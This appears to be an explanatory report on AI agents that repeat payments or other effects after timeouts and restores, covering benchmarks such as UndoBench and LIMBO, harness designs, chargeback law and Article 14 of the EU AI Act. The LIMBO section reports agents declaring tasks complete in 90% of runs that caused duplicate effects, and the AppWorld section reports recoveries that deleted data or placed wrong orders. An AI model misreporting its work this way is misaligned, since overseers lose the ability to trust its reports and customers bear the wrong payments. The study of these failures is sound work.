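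A central gateway can also halt all the agents. By default, Tallam's design blocks an action if a system needed to enforce the decision is unavailable. This prevents uncontrolled actions, but it can also block a compensation that the shop urgently needs. Bhadane and colleagues allow emergency access as long as the company logs its use. If an employee uses it to cancel the $80 refund directly with the payment service, the gateway's log has to include the cancellation. Otherwise, a later rollback could charge the customer for money that the shop has already recovered.

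## UndoBench: payments and other effects repeated after a retry

A shop can refund too much even when its agent understands the complaint and chooses the right amount. Suppose the agent asks the payment service to refund $40 for the one missing lamp. The service pays, but the connection breaks before its reply arrives, so the agent sees only a timeout. The agent sends the request again, and the service pays another $40, bringing the customer's refund to $80.

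Engineers call this fault a lost acknowledgement. The agent can't tell it from a request that never arrived, so it may pay the customer twice if it retries or not at all if it gives up.

If the service supports idempotency keys, the agent can safely repeat a request with the same key until it gets a reply. The service stores the key with the result of the first request. If another request arrives with that key, the service returns the stored result without paying again.

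### Paired runs with and without a fault

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents recover from lost acknowledgements. Its main study used 12 simulated workflows, such as renewing a subscription, sending a wire transfer and paging an engineer.

Each trial ran a workflow twice from the same starting point, once undisturbed and once with a fault. In the faulted run, the service made the change and the benchmark then dropped the service's reply. The researchers calculated the recovery rate only from pairs in which the undisturbed run succeeded, because an agent that cannot do the task without a fault would fail the faulted run however well it recovers. If an agent completes 80 of 100 undisturbed runs, and also completes the faulted run in 40 of those 80 pairs, its recovery rate is 50%.

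A faulted run counts as recovered only if the final state is correct and every required effect happened exactly once. One program checks the final state, and another checks the list of changes that the services made. The second check catches duplicates that leave the final state looking correct.

The study compared three recovery methods. Naive retry repeats a failed call up to three times, waiting longer each time. The second method also retries, but attaches a key computed from the task, the tool and the inputs. The third keeps a journal of calls on the agent's machine, but cannot query the services or run compensating actions.

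Over 2,880 pairs, the agents completed 83.54% of the undisturbed runs. Their recovery rate was 46.72%.

| Method | Recovery rate | Trials with a duplicate effect |
|---|---|---|
| Naive retry | 42.77% | 53.33% |
| Idempotency keys | 53.49% | 45.42% |
| Local journal | 43.89% | 51.67% |

### Keys that most services ignored

Keys reduced duplicates so little because only three of the 12 endpoints (the addresses where services receive requests) supported them. On those three, agents with keys recovered every time and caused no duplicates. Naive retry duplicated 60% of subscription renewals and 35% of wire transfers.

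Three other workflows were safe for different reasons. Git, for example, refuses to create a second tag with the same name. The remaining six endpoints had no such protection, and on five of them, every trial with keys still produced a duplicate.

It is uncertain how much keys improve recovery overall, because the gain depends on so few workflows. Its 95% interval runs from zero to 24 percentage points. Sah and colleagues got clearer evidence from a further test, in which they added key support to all 12 endpoints. The recovery rate reached 97.24%, and no trial produced a duplicate. Most of the remaining failures occurred before the model had called any tool.

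That test used newer commercial models, while the main study used Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B, two small open models. The newer models did no better on the original endpoints:

| | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed runs completed | 80.69% | 77.71% |
| Recovery rate, naive retry | 21.08% | 21.89% |
| Recovery rate, keys | 33.33% | 33.07% |
| Trials with duplicates, naive retry | 65.62% | 51.25% |
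| Trials with duplicates, keys | 53.96% | 41.67% |

### Faults before, during and after the change

The right response depends on when the fault occurs. Sah and colleagues tested the two commercial models on four workflows with faults at three different moments. They also added a fourth method, which checks the service before it retries. The table gives the recovery rates:

| Method | Before the change | Partway through | After the change, reply lost |
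|---|---|---|---|
| Naive retry | 77.2% | 0% | 43.1% |
| Idempotency keys | 77.4% | 0% | 46.0% |
| Local journal | 76.7% | 0% | 45.6% |
| Check, then retry | 76.9% | 25.9% | 75.0% |

If the fault comes before the change, nothing has happened yet, so a plain retry is safe and the more elaborate methods offer no advantage over it.

A fault partway through a workflow leaves it half done, and a key for a single call cannot repair that. Checking first helped in only one of the four workflows, the release of a new version of a cloud service. The check showed that the new version was already running, so the agent skipped that step and switched the traffic over. In the Git workflow, the interrupted command had left a lock file that blocked every further attempt, and the agent had no permitted way to remove it. In the storage workflow, the check could not detect the partial upload, so the agent uploaded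 the file again.

When only the reply is missing, checking whether the change took place before retrying is much better than a blind retry. But the test favours caution, because the change has always taken place. In a separate test on all 12 workflows, the checking method did not retry when it could not see the result, and this counted as a recovery. In practice, some requests time out because they never arrived, and an agent that did not retry them would leave the customer without a refund.

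### When the model decides whether to retry

UndoBench's naive method repeats calls by a fixed rule, so its duplicate rates are weak evidence of the model's own judgment. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested that judgment with LIMBO, a benchmark of six simulated services that handle payments, email, social media posts, support tickets, data and software releases. Nine models worked on tasks in which LIMBO disturbed a request, and each model decided how to respond. LIMBO then counted the effects that actually occurred.

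The results depend on whether an immediate check could reveal what had happened. It could after a lost acknowledgement, a misleading error message or a half-finished batch, but not when the first request was still on its way and took effect later. When the network delivered one request twice, the agent saw an ordinary success and had no reason to check.

| Model | Duplicates when a check would help | First request still on its way | Request delivered twice |
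|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 25% | 74% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0% | 46% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1% | 65% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 68% | 74% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14% | 59% | 74% |
| Grok 4.7 | 11% | 72% | 75% |
| MAI-Code 1.1 Flash | 43% | 70% | 75% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 21% | 71% | 75% |
| GPT-4.1 | 83% | 84% | 85% |

The six strongest models duplicated 0.5% of the requests whose acknowledgement was lost, because they usually checked before retrying. The rates in UndoBench are far higher, probably because of its fixed retry rule. When Li added automatic retries that the model could not see, Gemini 3.8 Flash's overall duplicate rate rose from 26% to 49%. Software libraries often retry by default, so a shop should turn off automatic retries for payments without an idempotency key.

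Each task in LIMBO also ended with an instruction to do everything exactly once. Without that instruction, the duplicate rate on faults that a check could resolve rose from 12% to 22%. Most of the increase came from the weaker models.

The agents rarely reported their duplicates. In 90% of the runs that produced a duplicate, the agent declared the task completed, so an employee who read only its final report would have no reason to check the payments.

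### Requests that arrive late

In one LIMBO run, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to publish a product announcement on a simulated LinkedIn, but the request timed out. It checked the list of posts, didn't find the announcement and published it again. The first request took effect 90 seconds after it was sent, so the announcement appeared twice. GPT-6 Astra faced the same fault but asked a human operator instead of publishing again.

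Li proves that no amount of checking can guarantee exactly one effect in this situation. The proof compares a case where the original request has vanished with one where it will take effect after a delay δ. Until the delay ends, every check gives the same answer in both cases, so an agent that relies on checks behaves identically.

An agent that always finishes the task must resend the request within some time T in the first case, so it also does this in the second. Let λ be the time before a completed change becomes visible to a check. If δ is greater than T + λ, the original request takes effect after the agent has already resent it, causing a duplicate. For example, if the shop's agent always resends within 10 minutes and the first refund takes 15, the customer is refunded twice.

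Waiting solves the problem only if the longest possible delay is known. When the delay was fixed at 90 seconds, waiting two minutes before the check produced exactly one effect in 99% of runs. Li then varied the delay between 40 seconds and two hours. Waiting an hour succeeded in only 84% of runs, which took an average of 50 simulated minutes each.

Keys worked better and faster. Li added them to every operation where a repeat could do harm, and the models attached them in 98% of runs. The duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. No duplicate occurred when a model retried a late request with its original key. The remaining duplicates occurred when a model sent the first request without a key or changed the key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1".

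Without keys, an unreliable check can be worse than none. Agents duplicated about 30% of the operations they could check and 13% of those they couldn't. They usually asked the operator when they had no check, but having one often gave them false confidence. The simulated operator always knew the truth, which a real employee might not.

### Failures in the agents' own code

UndoBench and LIMBO both introduce faults deliberately. In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) looked for failures that occurred naturally in recorded runs from AppWorld, a simulated set of shopping, mail, payment and other apps. Agents in AppWorld write short programs that make several calls. If a program adds a product to a cart, creates an address and then fails while placing the order, the first two changes remain. The agent usually rewrites the program and runs it from the start.

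The researchers could determine the outcome of 143 such cases, and in 30 of them the recovery did harm that remained at the end of the run. After adjusting for how they chose the sample, they estimate the rate of lasting harm at about one in four. Twenty of the 30 recoveries repeated an earlier effect. The other ten deleted existing data or made a wrong new change, such as ordering the wrong product. Idempotency keys are not designed to prevent these errors. Almost all the cases came from the shopping app, and most of the models were old, so the rate may not apply to current agents.

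The researchers also asked a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, to label each operation so that a wrapper could recognize repeats. In this pilot with 17 failed runs, the labels did not noticeably reduce harm, because the model gave the same operation a new label when it rewrote the program. The stronger models in LIMBO mostly reused their keys, but they were repeating a single call that was still in their context.

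### A restore that pays twice

After a restore, the agent's context no longer contains the earlier call. Zheng and colleagues illustrate this in *ACRFence* with a $500 transfer to Bob. The agent generates a reference number and the bank completes the transfer. The agent then asks another service to confirm the receipt, and a malformed reply crashes the agent. The harness restores the checkpoint from before the transfer. The agent concludes that it still has to pay Bob, generates a new reference number and sends another $500. The bank has never seen this number, so it treats the request as a new transfer, and Bob receives $1,000 in total.

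The new request may have different wording even at a temperature of 0, because small rounding differences in the hardware can change the model's output. A key derived from the original request may then fail to match the new one, as Wang and colleagues point out.

Zheng and colleagues reproduced the accident with Claude Code, the model Qwen3-32B and a simulated bank. The agent paid twice in all 10 runs with a restore and in none of the 10 runs without one. They always placed the checkpoint just before the payment, so the result confirms the mechanism but does not show how often real restores repeat a payment.

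UndoBench also surveyed 12 agent frameworks and found reports of related problems in all of them. CrewAI users reported that emails went out again, n8n users reported repeated charges, and tools in LangGraph ran again when an agent resumed. None of the 12 ensured that an outside action would happen only once. Someone could also trigger such repeats deliberately, so a service should keep its own record of the payments and single-use approvals it has already processed.

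The harness, not the model, should therefore create the key and store it outside the checkpoint, so that a restored agent sends its second request with the same key as the first. This works only if the harness recognizes that both requests are for the same payment.

### Asking the service what happened

Before it retries, the harness can ask the payment service whether the refund went through. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*, set out what the harness must know to interpret the answer:

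| Information about the service | Why the shop needs it |
|---|---|
| How long a key remains valid | After that, the same key may lead to a second refund |
| How soon a completed refund appears in a query | Until then, an empty answer proves nothing |
| The longest time an accepted request can take | A refund may still be on its way |
| Whether a reply confirms receipt or completion | A received request may still fail |

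An empty answer therefore justifies a new request only if both delays have passed or the new request includes a key that is still valid. Banks already combine a query with a fixed identifier. According to *Accountable AI Delegation in Banking* (2026), a bank that uses FedNow, the US Federal Reserve's instant payment service, can ask for the status of a transfer and, if FedNow finds no match, resend the transfer with its original message identifier.

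Zhu and colleagues built a program that works out which step is safe in every situation consistent with the evidence. It can recommend a query, a wait, a retry, a compensating action or a handover to a person. With these recommendations, two language models safely completed 30 of 58 simulated tasks, compared with 9 when they received only the evidence. They still failed to complete almost half the tasks safely, even though the program knew in advance every way in which each service might behave, which a shop rarely knows. Some of these cases need a person who can phone the payment service. If the service confirms a duplicate, the shop can charge back the surplus like any other wrong payment.

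### A log of outside effects

The harness can also keep its own log of outside effects where a restore won't overwrite it. If the log shows a completed $40 refund for the order, a restored agent doesn't need to query the service to check whether the refund went through.

But the log can miss a payment's result, because making the payment and recording its result are two operations. *L3M* (2026), a design for an agent runtime, points out that a crash between them leaves the result unrecorded. Writing the entry before the call doesn't solve this, because the log then shows that the agent meant to pay, but not whether it did. UndoBench's local journal had the same weakness, which explains why it barely improved on naive retry.

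*Nexus* (2026), which describes another runtime, tests this moment. In 24 runs of a six-step task, the agent crashed after an outside service had completed the third step but before the agent could record it. All 24 runs eventually produced the correct output, but together they caused 174 outside effects instead of the 144 expected at one per step.

A cautious system pauses when it finds a call without a result. One version in the Nexus test did this, and no further effect occurred until somebody explicitly ordered a retry. *Agent libOS* (2026) has a similar rule that blocks automatic repetition until there is enough evidence of what happened. The pause prevents a duplicate, but the customer may have to wait for an employee to look into the refund.

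### Returning the recorded result or starting a new branch

Once the log contains a result, the harness can reuse it instead of making the call again. AgentRewind, the system by Zhuang and colleagues, does this for everything before the chosen checkpoint. It returns the recorded model replies and tool results without contacting the model or the tools, so the effects of those tool calls don't recur. Everything after the checkpoint runs live, so the agent can still repeat a refund it first issued after that point.

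ACRFence, the remedy Zheng and colleagues propose, also covers that case. A gateway would log every irreversible call. After a restore, a second language model would compare each new call with the log, ignoring details that normally change, such as reference numbers and times, and checking those that show the call's purpose, such as the amount and the recipient.

If the restored agent tries to send Bob $500 again, ACRFence would return the bank's original reply without sending the bank a new request. If the agent tries to pay somebody else instead, ACRFence would block the call, show the earlier payment and require the agent to declare a new branch. Allowing a new branch matters because people often restore an agent so that it can try something different. The declaration makes clear that the second payment is in addition to the first $500, which it does not recover.

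Zheng and colleagues did not implement ACRFence, so nobody knows how often the second model would misjudge a call. If it mistook a genuine second payment to Bob for a repeat, he would not receive the money, but the agent would proceed as if the bank had paid him. If it mistook a repeat for a new payment, it would ask for a new branch, and a careless approval would let the duplicate through.

Trofimov and Novikov's evidence shows how difficult the comparison is. They calculated what would have happened if a program had blocked every call that matched an earlier successful one. Depending on how strictly it compared the inputs, the program would have caught all the harmful calls in 14 to 18 of the 30 harmful recoveries. In 30 cases, it would also have blocked calls that the task required. For example, an agent that empties a cart after a rejected order has to add the same product again. In the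 shop, a customer might also be owed two $40 refunds for lamps missing from two different orders.

Identifying a payment by the debt it settles is safer. *Mnemosyne* (2026), a system for checking agents' proposed actions, links each payment to an obligation, such as the deposit for a particular hotel booking. If an agent proposes a second payment for the same deposit under a new key, Mnemosyne rejects it or refers it for investigation. The shop could define each obligation by the order and the missing item, which would distinguish the two customers' lamps as well as two lamps in one order. Somebody has to define the obligations in advance for every type of payment.

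### A proof about safe restores

Even if repeated payments are blocked, a restored agent may choose an action that conflicts with one it took before the restore. *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that buys one laptop for a school. The agent saves a checkpoint, obtains the school's approval for a single purchase and authorizes payment to supplier R. It then restores the checkpoint to compare supplier L. The restored workspace has no record of the approval or the payment, so the agent may ask for approval again or pay L as well.

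Their checker decides whether such a restore is safe. It relies on a record that the agent cannot change, and it works in four steps:

1. It lists every order of calls in which the task could still finish without breaking the school's rules.
2. It removes an order if following it could leave some result that the task still requires with no permitted way to finish.
3. It repeats the second step until nothing changes, because removing one order can make another unsafe.
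4. If any orders remain, it permits exactly those. If none remain, it rejects the restore and returns a proof that no set of rules could make it safe.

The repetition in step 3 matters when two plans are each safe alone. Suppose a company must be able to release software in two ways. A normal release needs approval before the software goes live, while an emergency release goes live first and needs a report afterwards. If the software goes live first, a normal release can no longer get its approval in time, so the checker removes the emergency order. The company's required emergency release then has no permitted way to finish, so the checker removes the normal order too and rejects the combined plan.

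The central theorem states that the checker accepts a change exactly when a safe way to carry it out exists. It covers restoring a checkpoint, splitting a task into branches and merging them again. Another theorem establishes what the record must contain:

- the remaining work and the results that the task still requires
- which calls refer to the same real action
- what the system has already authorized and how far the work has got
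- which rules apply to a call that is under way during the restore

If any of these is missing, the checker can't always distinguish a safe situation from an unsafe one. For example, a list of calls and approvals is not enough if it doesn't show whether a new "approve purchase" call refers to the old purchase or a different one.

The researchers verified the core of the theory in Lean, a program that checks proofs, and proved the more general parts by hand. In their measurements, the checker took at most 54 milliseconds for tasks with up to 128 possible results. The time can grow exponentially when many calls may happen in any order.

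As with a gateway, the guarantee holds only if every call passes through the trusted system. The developers must register a finite set of possible calls for the checker to examine, and the system must be able to switch to new rules in a single step. Somebody must also have written rules that express what the school wants.

Finally, the proof covers what the system authorizes but not what the outside service then does. In the shop, the checker could stop a restored agent from authorizing the $40 refund a second time. But if the reply to the first request never arrived, the shop would still have to check with the payment service whether the customer received the money.

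## A proposal for reversing actions that involve other parties

If a shop refunds a customer twice for the same lamp, it has to ask for the money back or charge the customer's card, and the customer may object. The shop can't restore the customer's bank balance from a checkpoint. The same problem arises whenever an agent deals with outsiders. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes shared systems for handling it.

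### What rollback infrastructure would include

Chan and colleagues use the term "agent infrastructure" for technical systems and shared protocols that are outside an agent and shape how it interacts with people, programs and institutions. They compare it to traffic lights, which make a road safer whoever is driving. Rollback is one of nine kinds of infrastructure they describe.

The proposed system would include a mechanism that voids or undoes an action, such as GoEX's return to a saved state, and an interface for requesting or performing the reversal. Within one company, an employee with the right authority may both request the reversal and perform it. When outsiders are involved, the agent's user usually makes the request, and a bank, a platform or an administrator decides whether to carry it out.

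Chan and colleagues suggest several uses:

- A user undoes what an agent did after it malfunctioned or an attacker hijacked it.
- The administrators of a message channel take down a worm, a message that hijacks the agents reading it and makes them pass it on.
- Two users let their agents trade on the condition that the deal is void if an independent third party finds that one agent manipulated the other.

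Banks can already void fraudulent payments, and social media companies can take down posts. Chan and colleagues propose making such systems easier for users to reach, preparing them for many more requests, and building them in fields that have none.

The proposal is a research agenda and includes no protocol or experiment. Chan and colleagues argue that rollback is useful even if few organizations adopt it. That is true for a company's own files, but a payment can be reversed only if the recipient or an intermediary takes part. They also treat the conditions for undoing an action as a separate question, though strangers are likely to disagree mostly about those conditions.

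They leave five research questions open:

- Should access to rollback depend on how reliable the agent is?
- How should rollback work with insurance?
- Does it affect businesses differently from ordinary refund policies?
- When do governments need to intervene?
- How could people abuse it?

### Three ways to pay for two lamps

Payments offer some evidence on these questions, because people have been reversing them for decades. Suppose a customer tells a shopping agent to buy one $40 lamp, and the agent buys two. The customer's chances of getting the second $40 back depend on how the agent paid.

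| | Card payment | US wire transfer | Stablecoin payment on a blockchain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can reverse it | The customer's bank, subject to the card network's ruling | The banks involved, if they agree | The shop, by making a new payment, or in rare cases the coin's issuer |
| Time limit | Usually 120 days, sometimes up to 540 | Cancellation is a right only until the bank accepts the order | None set |
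| Grounds | Fraud, missing authorization, processing errors, problems with the goods | After payment, an unauthorized order or certain mistakes | For the issuer, usually a court order or an official request |
| Who usually bears the loss | The shop | The sender | The sender |

A card reversal, or chargeback, passes through the customer's bank (the issuer) and the shop's bank (the acquirer). Mastercard's *Chargebacks Made Simple Guide* (2023) describes the steps:

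1. The issuer returns the payment with a reason, and Mastercard moves the money back from the acquirer.
2. The acquirer accepts this or rejects it with supporting documents. If it rejects the chargeback, the money moves to the acquirer again.
3. The issuer gives up or takes the case to arbitration, where Mastercard decides who pays.
4. The losing bank has 45 days to appeal.

The $80 can therefore change hands several times before anyone knows who will keep it. Visa's 2024 guidelines for merchants warn that a shop can lose both the payment and the goods. If the shop's account is empty, the acquirer covers the loss.

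According to the payment company Adyen, customers usually have 120 days to dispute a payment, but may have up to 540 in cases such as travel bookings and pre-orders. If goods never arrive because the seller has gone bankrupt, Visa counts the 120 days from the last date the customer expected them.

Wire transfers, which are governed by state laws based on Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, have no comparable procedure. According to the law firm Goodwin's briefing *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), if a customer and a bank agree on a security procedure in advance and the bank follows it in good faith, the payment generally binds the customer even if nobody authorized it.

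Once the recipient's bank has accepted the money, Article 4A allows cancellation only for an unauthorized order or for a mistake such as a duplicate, a wrong recipient or an excessive amount. The customer's agent did order two lamps, so the shop could argue that $80 was the right amount.

A stablecoin is a digital token designed to keep a steady value, typically one dollar, and is recorded on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. The law firm FBT Gibbons describes x402, a Coinbase protocol that lets an agent pay a website in stablecoins without human involvement. The payment settles instantly, and neither side has a right to reverse it. Many stablecoin issuers can freeze or reverse transfers, but most do so only when a court or the authorities ask. If an agent pays this way to save a card fee, its user loses the right to a chargeback.

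### When the agent had permission but chose badly

Even with a card, the customer's case is uncertain. The rules mainly distinguish payments the customer authorized from those the customer did not. Here the customer authorized the agent but didn't want the second lamp. Neither the Mastercard guide nor the Visa guidelines list an agent's misunderstanding as a ground for a chargeback.

US law presumes, Goodwin explains, that consumers who give an agent their credentials have authorized its electronic transfers from their bank account, even if the agent exceeds its instructions. The agent's apparent authority may also be enough to authorize a credit card payment, but the customer can still dispute the charge if the goods were not accepted or not delivered as agreed.

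Goodwin considers the position between customers and their banks largely settled. FBT Gibbons is more cautious. In its example, an agent buys the wrong replacement filter at twice the price, and the customer may have no protection because a rule was written with only two parties in mind.

*AI Agent Chargeback Liability* (2026), a guide by Chargeflow, which sells dispute services, reports that Visa's rules of October 2026 hold cardholders responsible for whatever a registered agent provider does, as if they had made the payment themselves. The rules set no special procedure for disputes, so it is unclear how much weight a bank should give this responsibility when a customer complains. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) reports that the British Treasury is asking whether the existing rules on consent, authentication and liability still suit payments by agents.

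Fortune (2026) reported in April that American Express plans to cover some of these errors itself. American Express' *The next generation of commerce* requires that the agent be registered and that it have sent the company a purchase request the customer approved. The customer must also try to return the goods first. If a customer asked for one lamp and the agent bought two, the error would probably qualify. A request for the "best" lamp would not, because nobody can verify whether the agent met it. Chargeflow notes that the announcement does not explain how merchants will be treated.

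### What the shop has done in the meantime

The customer wants the mistake voided, but the shop has acted on the order. It has packed two lamps, paid a courier, and perhaps ordered more stock and spent the $80. From the shop's side, nothing went wrong, because it received a valid order and delivered what the order specified.

The cost of a reversal grows with this reliance. If the customer cancels within an hour, the shop takes one lamp out of the box. A week later, somebody has to pay for return postage and check the lamp for damage. After four months, the shop may no longer sell that model. Chan and colleagues add that merchants will find it hard to predict demand if the number of reversed orders varies widely. They expect some businesses to resist rollback for this reason, and suggest that governments could encourage rollback if its advantages outweigh these drawbacks.

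A short cancellation period before shipping would reduce the conflict. The shop could send the customer a confirmation with a cancellation link as soon as the agent orders, then wait a few hours before packing. Chargeflow recommends something similar. Both sides would know that the sale was not yet final, but every customer would wait longer for delivery.

Some customers will miss the confirmation, or let the same agent read it. They might notice the error only when two lamps arrive, so they also need a later remedy. It would then be fairer for the customer to return the unwanted lamp and pay the postage than for the shop to lose both the lamp and the money.

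The shop also needs to know promptly when a customer asks for a reversal. Otherwise the shop may issue an ordinary refund while the customer's bank returns the same money through a chargeback. Mastercard's guide mentions such double credits and bars banks from using a compliance case, one of the network's procedures, to settle them.

### False claims of agent error

A customer who simply regrets buying two lamps could blame the agent. Goodwin expects some customers to present this as a problem with acceptance or delivery, because card law recognizes those grounds. The shop has less evidence than usual to defend itself. It can often show that an ordinary order came from someone who used the customer's device to look at the lamps and put two in the cart, but Chargeflow points out that when an agent places the order, the device and network address may belong to the company that runs the agent.

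The best evidence is a record of the instruction that the customer approved before the purchase. If it reads "one lamp, at most $50", an order for two lamps clearly exceeds it. Many instructions leave more room for argument. In an example from Goodwin, an agent books a connecting flight that meets every stated condition but leaves one hour to clear customs and check the bags in again. The customer could argue that a usable connection was an obvious condition, and the airline could reply that it sold exactly the ticket the agent requested.

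Someone also has to keep the record. A copy held by the card network, or by the independent third party that Chan and colleagues suggest, would be more reliable than one held by the agent's provider, which has an interest in showing that its agent followed instructions.

The number of card disputes was rising before agents did much shopping. The Paypers reports that Visa handled 106 million in 2025, 35% more than in 2019. Growth in card payments may explain part of the increase. The Paypers names "friendly fraud", in which a customer disputes a genuine purchase, as one reason for the cost of disputes. Chargeflow found no public figure for how often customers dispute agents' orders, so it is not yet clear whether agents make the problem worse.

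### Does easy reversal make people careless?

Chan and colleagues warn of moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when somebody else bears the consequences. If reversal is easy, users have less reason to watch their agents, and developers have less reason to build good oversight. Whoever operates or funds the rollback bears the consequences of the resulting errors.

Suppose an agent wastes $40 on 5% of its orders. Without reversal, the user loses an average of $2 per order. If checking an order takes effort the user values at $1 and catches every error, checking is worthwhile. If reversal is free, the user loses nothing from an error and has no financial reason to check. The shop, the bank or an insurer then bears the average loss of $2 per order.

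Chan and colleagues suggest restoring the user's incentive to check orders through insurance terms such as a deductible, the part of each loss that the user still pays. With a $25 deductible, an unchecked order costs the user an average of $1.25, so checking is worthwhile again. If the agent wastes money on only 2% of orders, the average loss is $0.80 even without any reversal. Checking would then cost more than it saves, so a user who skips it isn't necessarily careless.

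A deductible puts pressure on users, who cannot repair a faulty agent. If access to rollback depended on the agent's record, its developer would face more pressure. American Express's registration requirement could do this if the company removed agents that made too many errors, but its published terms contain no error limit.

Strict terms could also make people less willing to use agents. People may let an agent buy things, and strangers may trade through agents, only because they can reverse a mistake. If the deductible is too high or the procedure too slow, they will lose that assurance.

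### Disclosures that nobody can take back

All these disputes are about money, which one party can return to another. Information is different because the recipient still has it after giving it back.

Suppose the shop's agent emails one customer's home address to another. If the message is still waiting to go out, the shop can delete it. Once the recipient has read it, the shop can send a retraction, ask the recipient to delete the message and warn the person whose address it was. Each step may reduce the harm, but the recipient still knows the address. Similarly, deleting a leaked file from a website stops new downloads from that site, but leaves existing copies and whatever people have learned from them.

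Chan and colleagues give a hijacked agent's theft of sensitive information as an example of an action users might want to undo. Rollback can do less about such a theft than the example suggests. Similarly, taking down a worm protects the agents that have not read it yet, but those that have may already be passing it on by another route.

Sometimes the owner can make the leaked information useless. A company can cancel a leaked password or access token within minutes, so anyone who reads it later gains nothing, although an intruder may already have used it. No one can cancel a home address, a diagnosis or a trade secret. Money may compensate the person affected, but it does not restore their privacy. Chan and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about physical injuries caused by an agent that controls a robot, and recommend preventing such actions or compensating for them.

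### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law already has a rule about reversing what an AI system produces, but it covers only high-risk systems. The rule is in Article 14 of the AI Act, which concerns human oversight. High-risk systems include stand-alone systems for sensitive purposes listed in the Act's Annex III, such as assessing a person's creditworthiness, and AI built into certain regulated products. They would not normally include a shopping agent or a refund agent.

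The European Commission's *Article 14* requires high-risk AI systems to provide the means for effective human oversight. As far as is "appropriate and proportionate", the people assigned to oversee a system must be able to decide not to use it, or to "disregard, override or reverse the output of the high-risk AI system". They must also be able to bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or a similar procedure.

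These requirements do not apply yet. The original date was August 2, 2026, according to Leaseurope, a trade association for the leasing industry. The law firm Cooley reports that an amending regulation took effect on July 27 of that year. Article 14 will now apply from December 2, 2027, to stand-alone high-risk systems and from August 2, 2028, to those embedded in products.

Reversing an output does not repair its consequences. Suppose a bank's system wrongly rejects a family's mortgage application. A loan officer who notices the error a month later can approve the loan, which corrects the bank's records. But by then the seller may have sold the house to somebody else, and the family may have lost a deposit.

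Article 14 gives the officer the means to change the decision. It sets no deadline for doing so, and it does not require the bank to tell the seller, find the family another house or repay the deposit. Any such duty would have to come from another law or from a contract. The stop button can prevent the system from rejecting the next applicant, but somebody still needs to review the cases of the families it has already rejected.

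When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, Article 14 requires at least two qualified people to separately confirm a match before the organization using the system acts on it. Acting on a wrong match can have consequences that nobody can reverse, such as a wrongful arrest. The law can waive the two-person check for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it considers it disproportionate.
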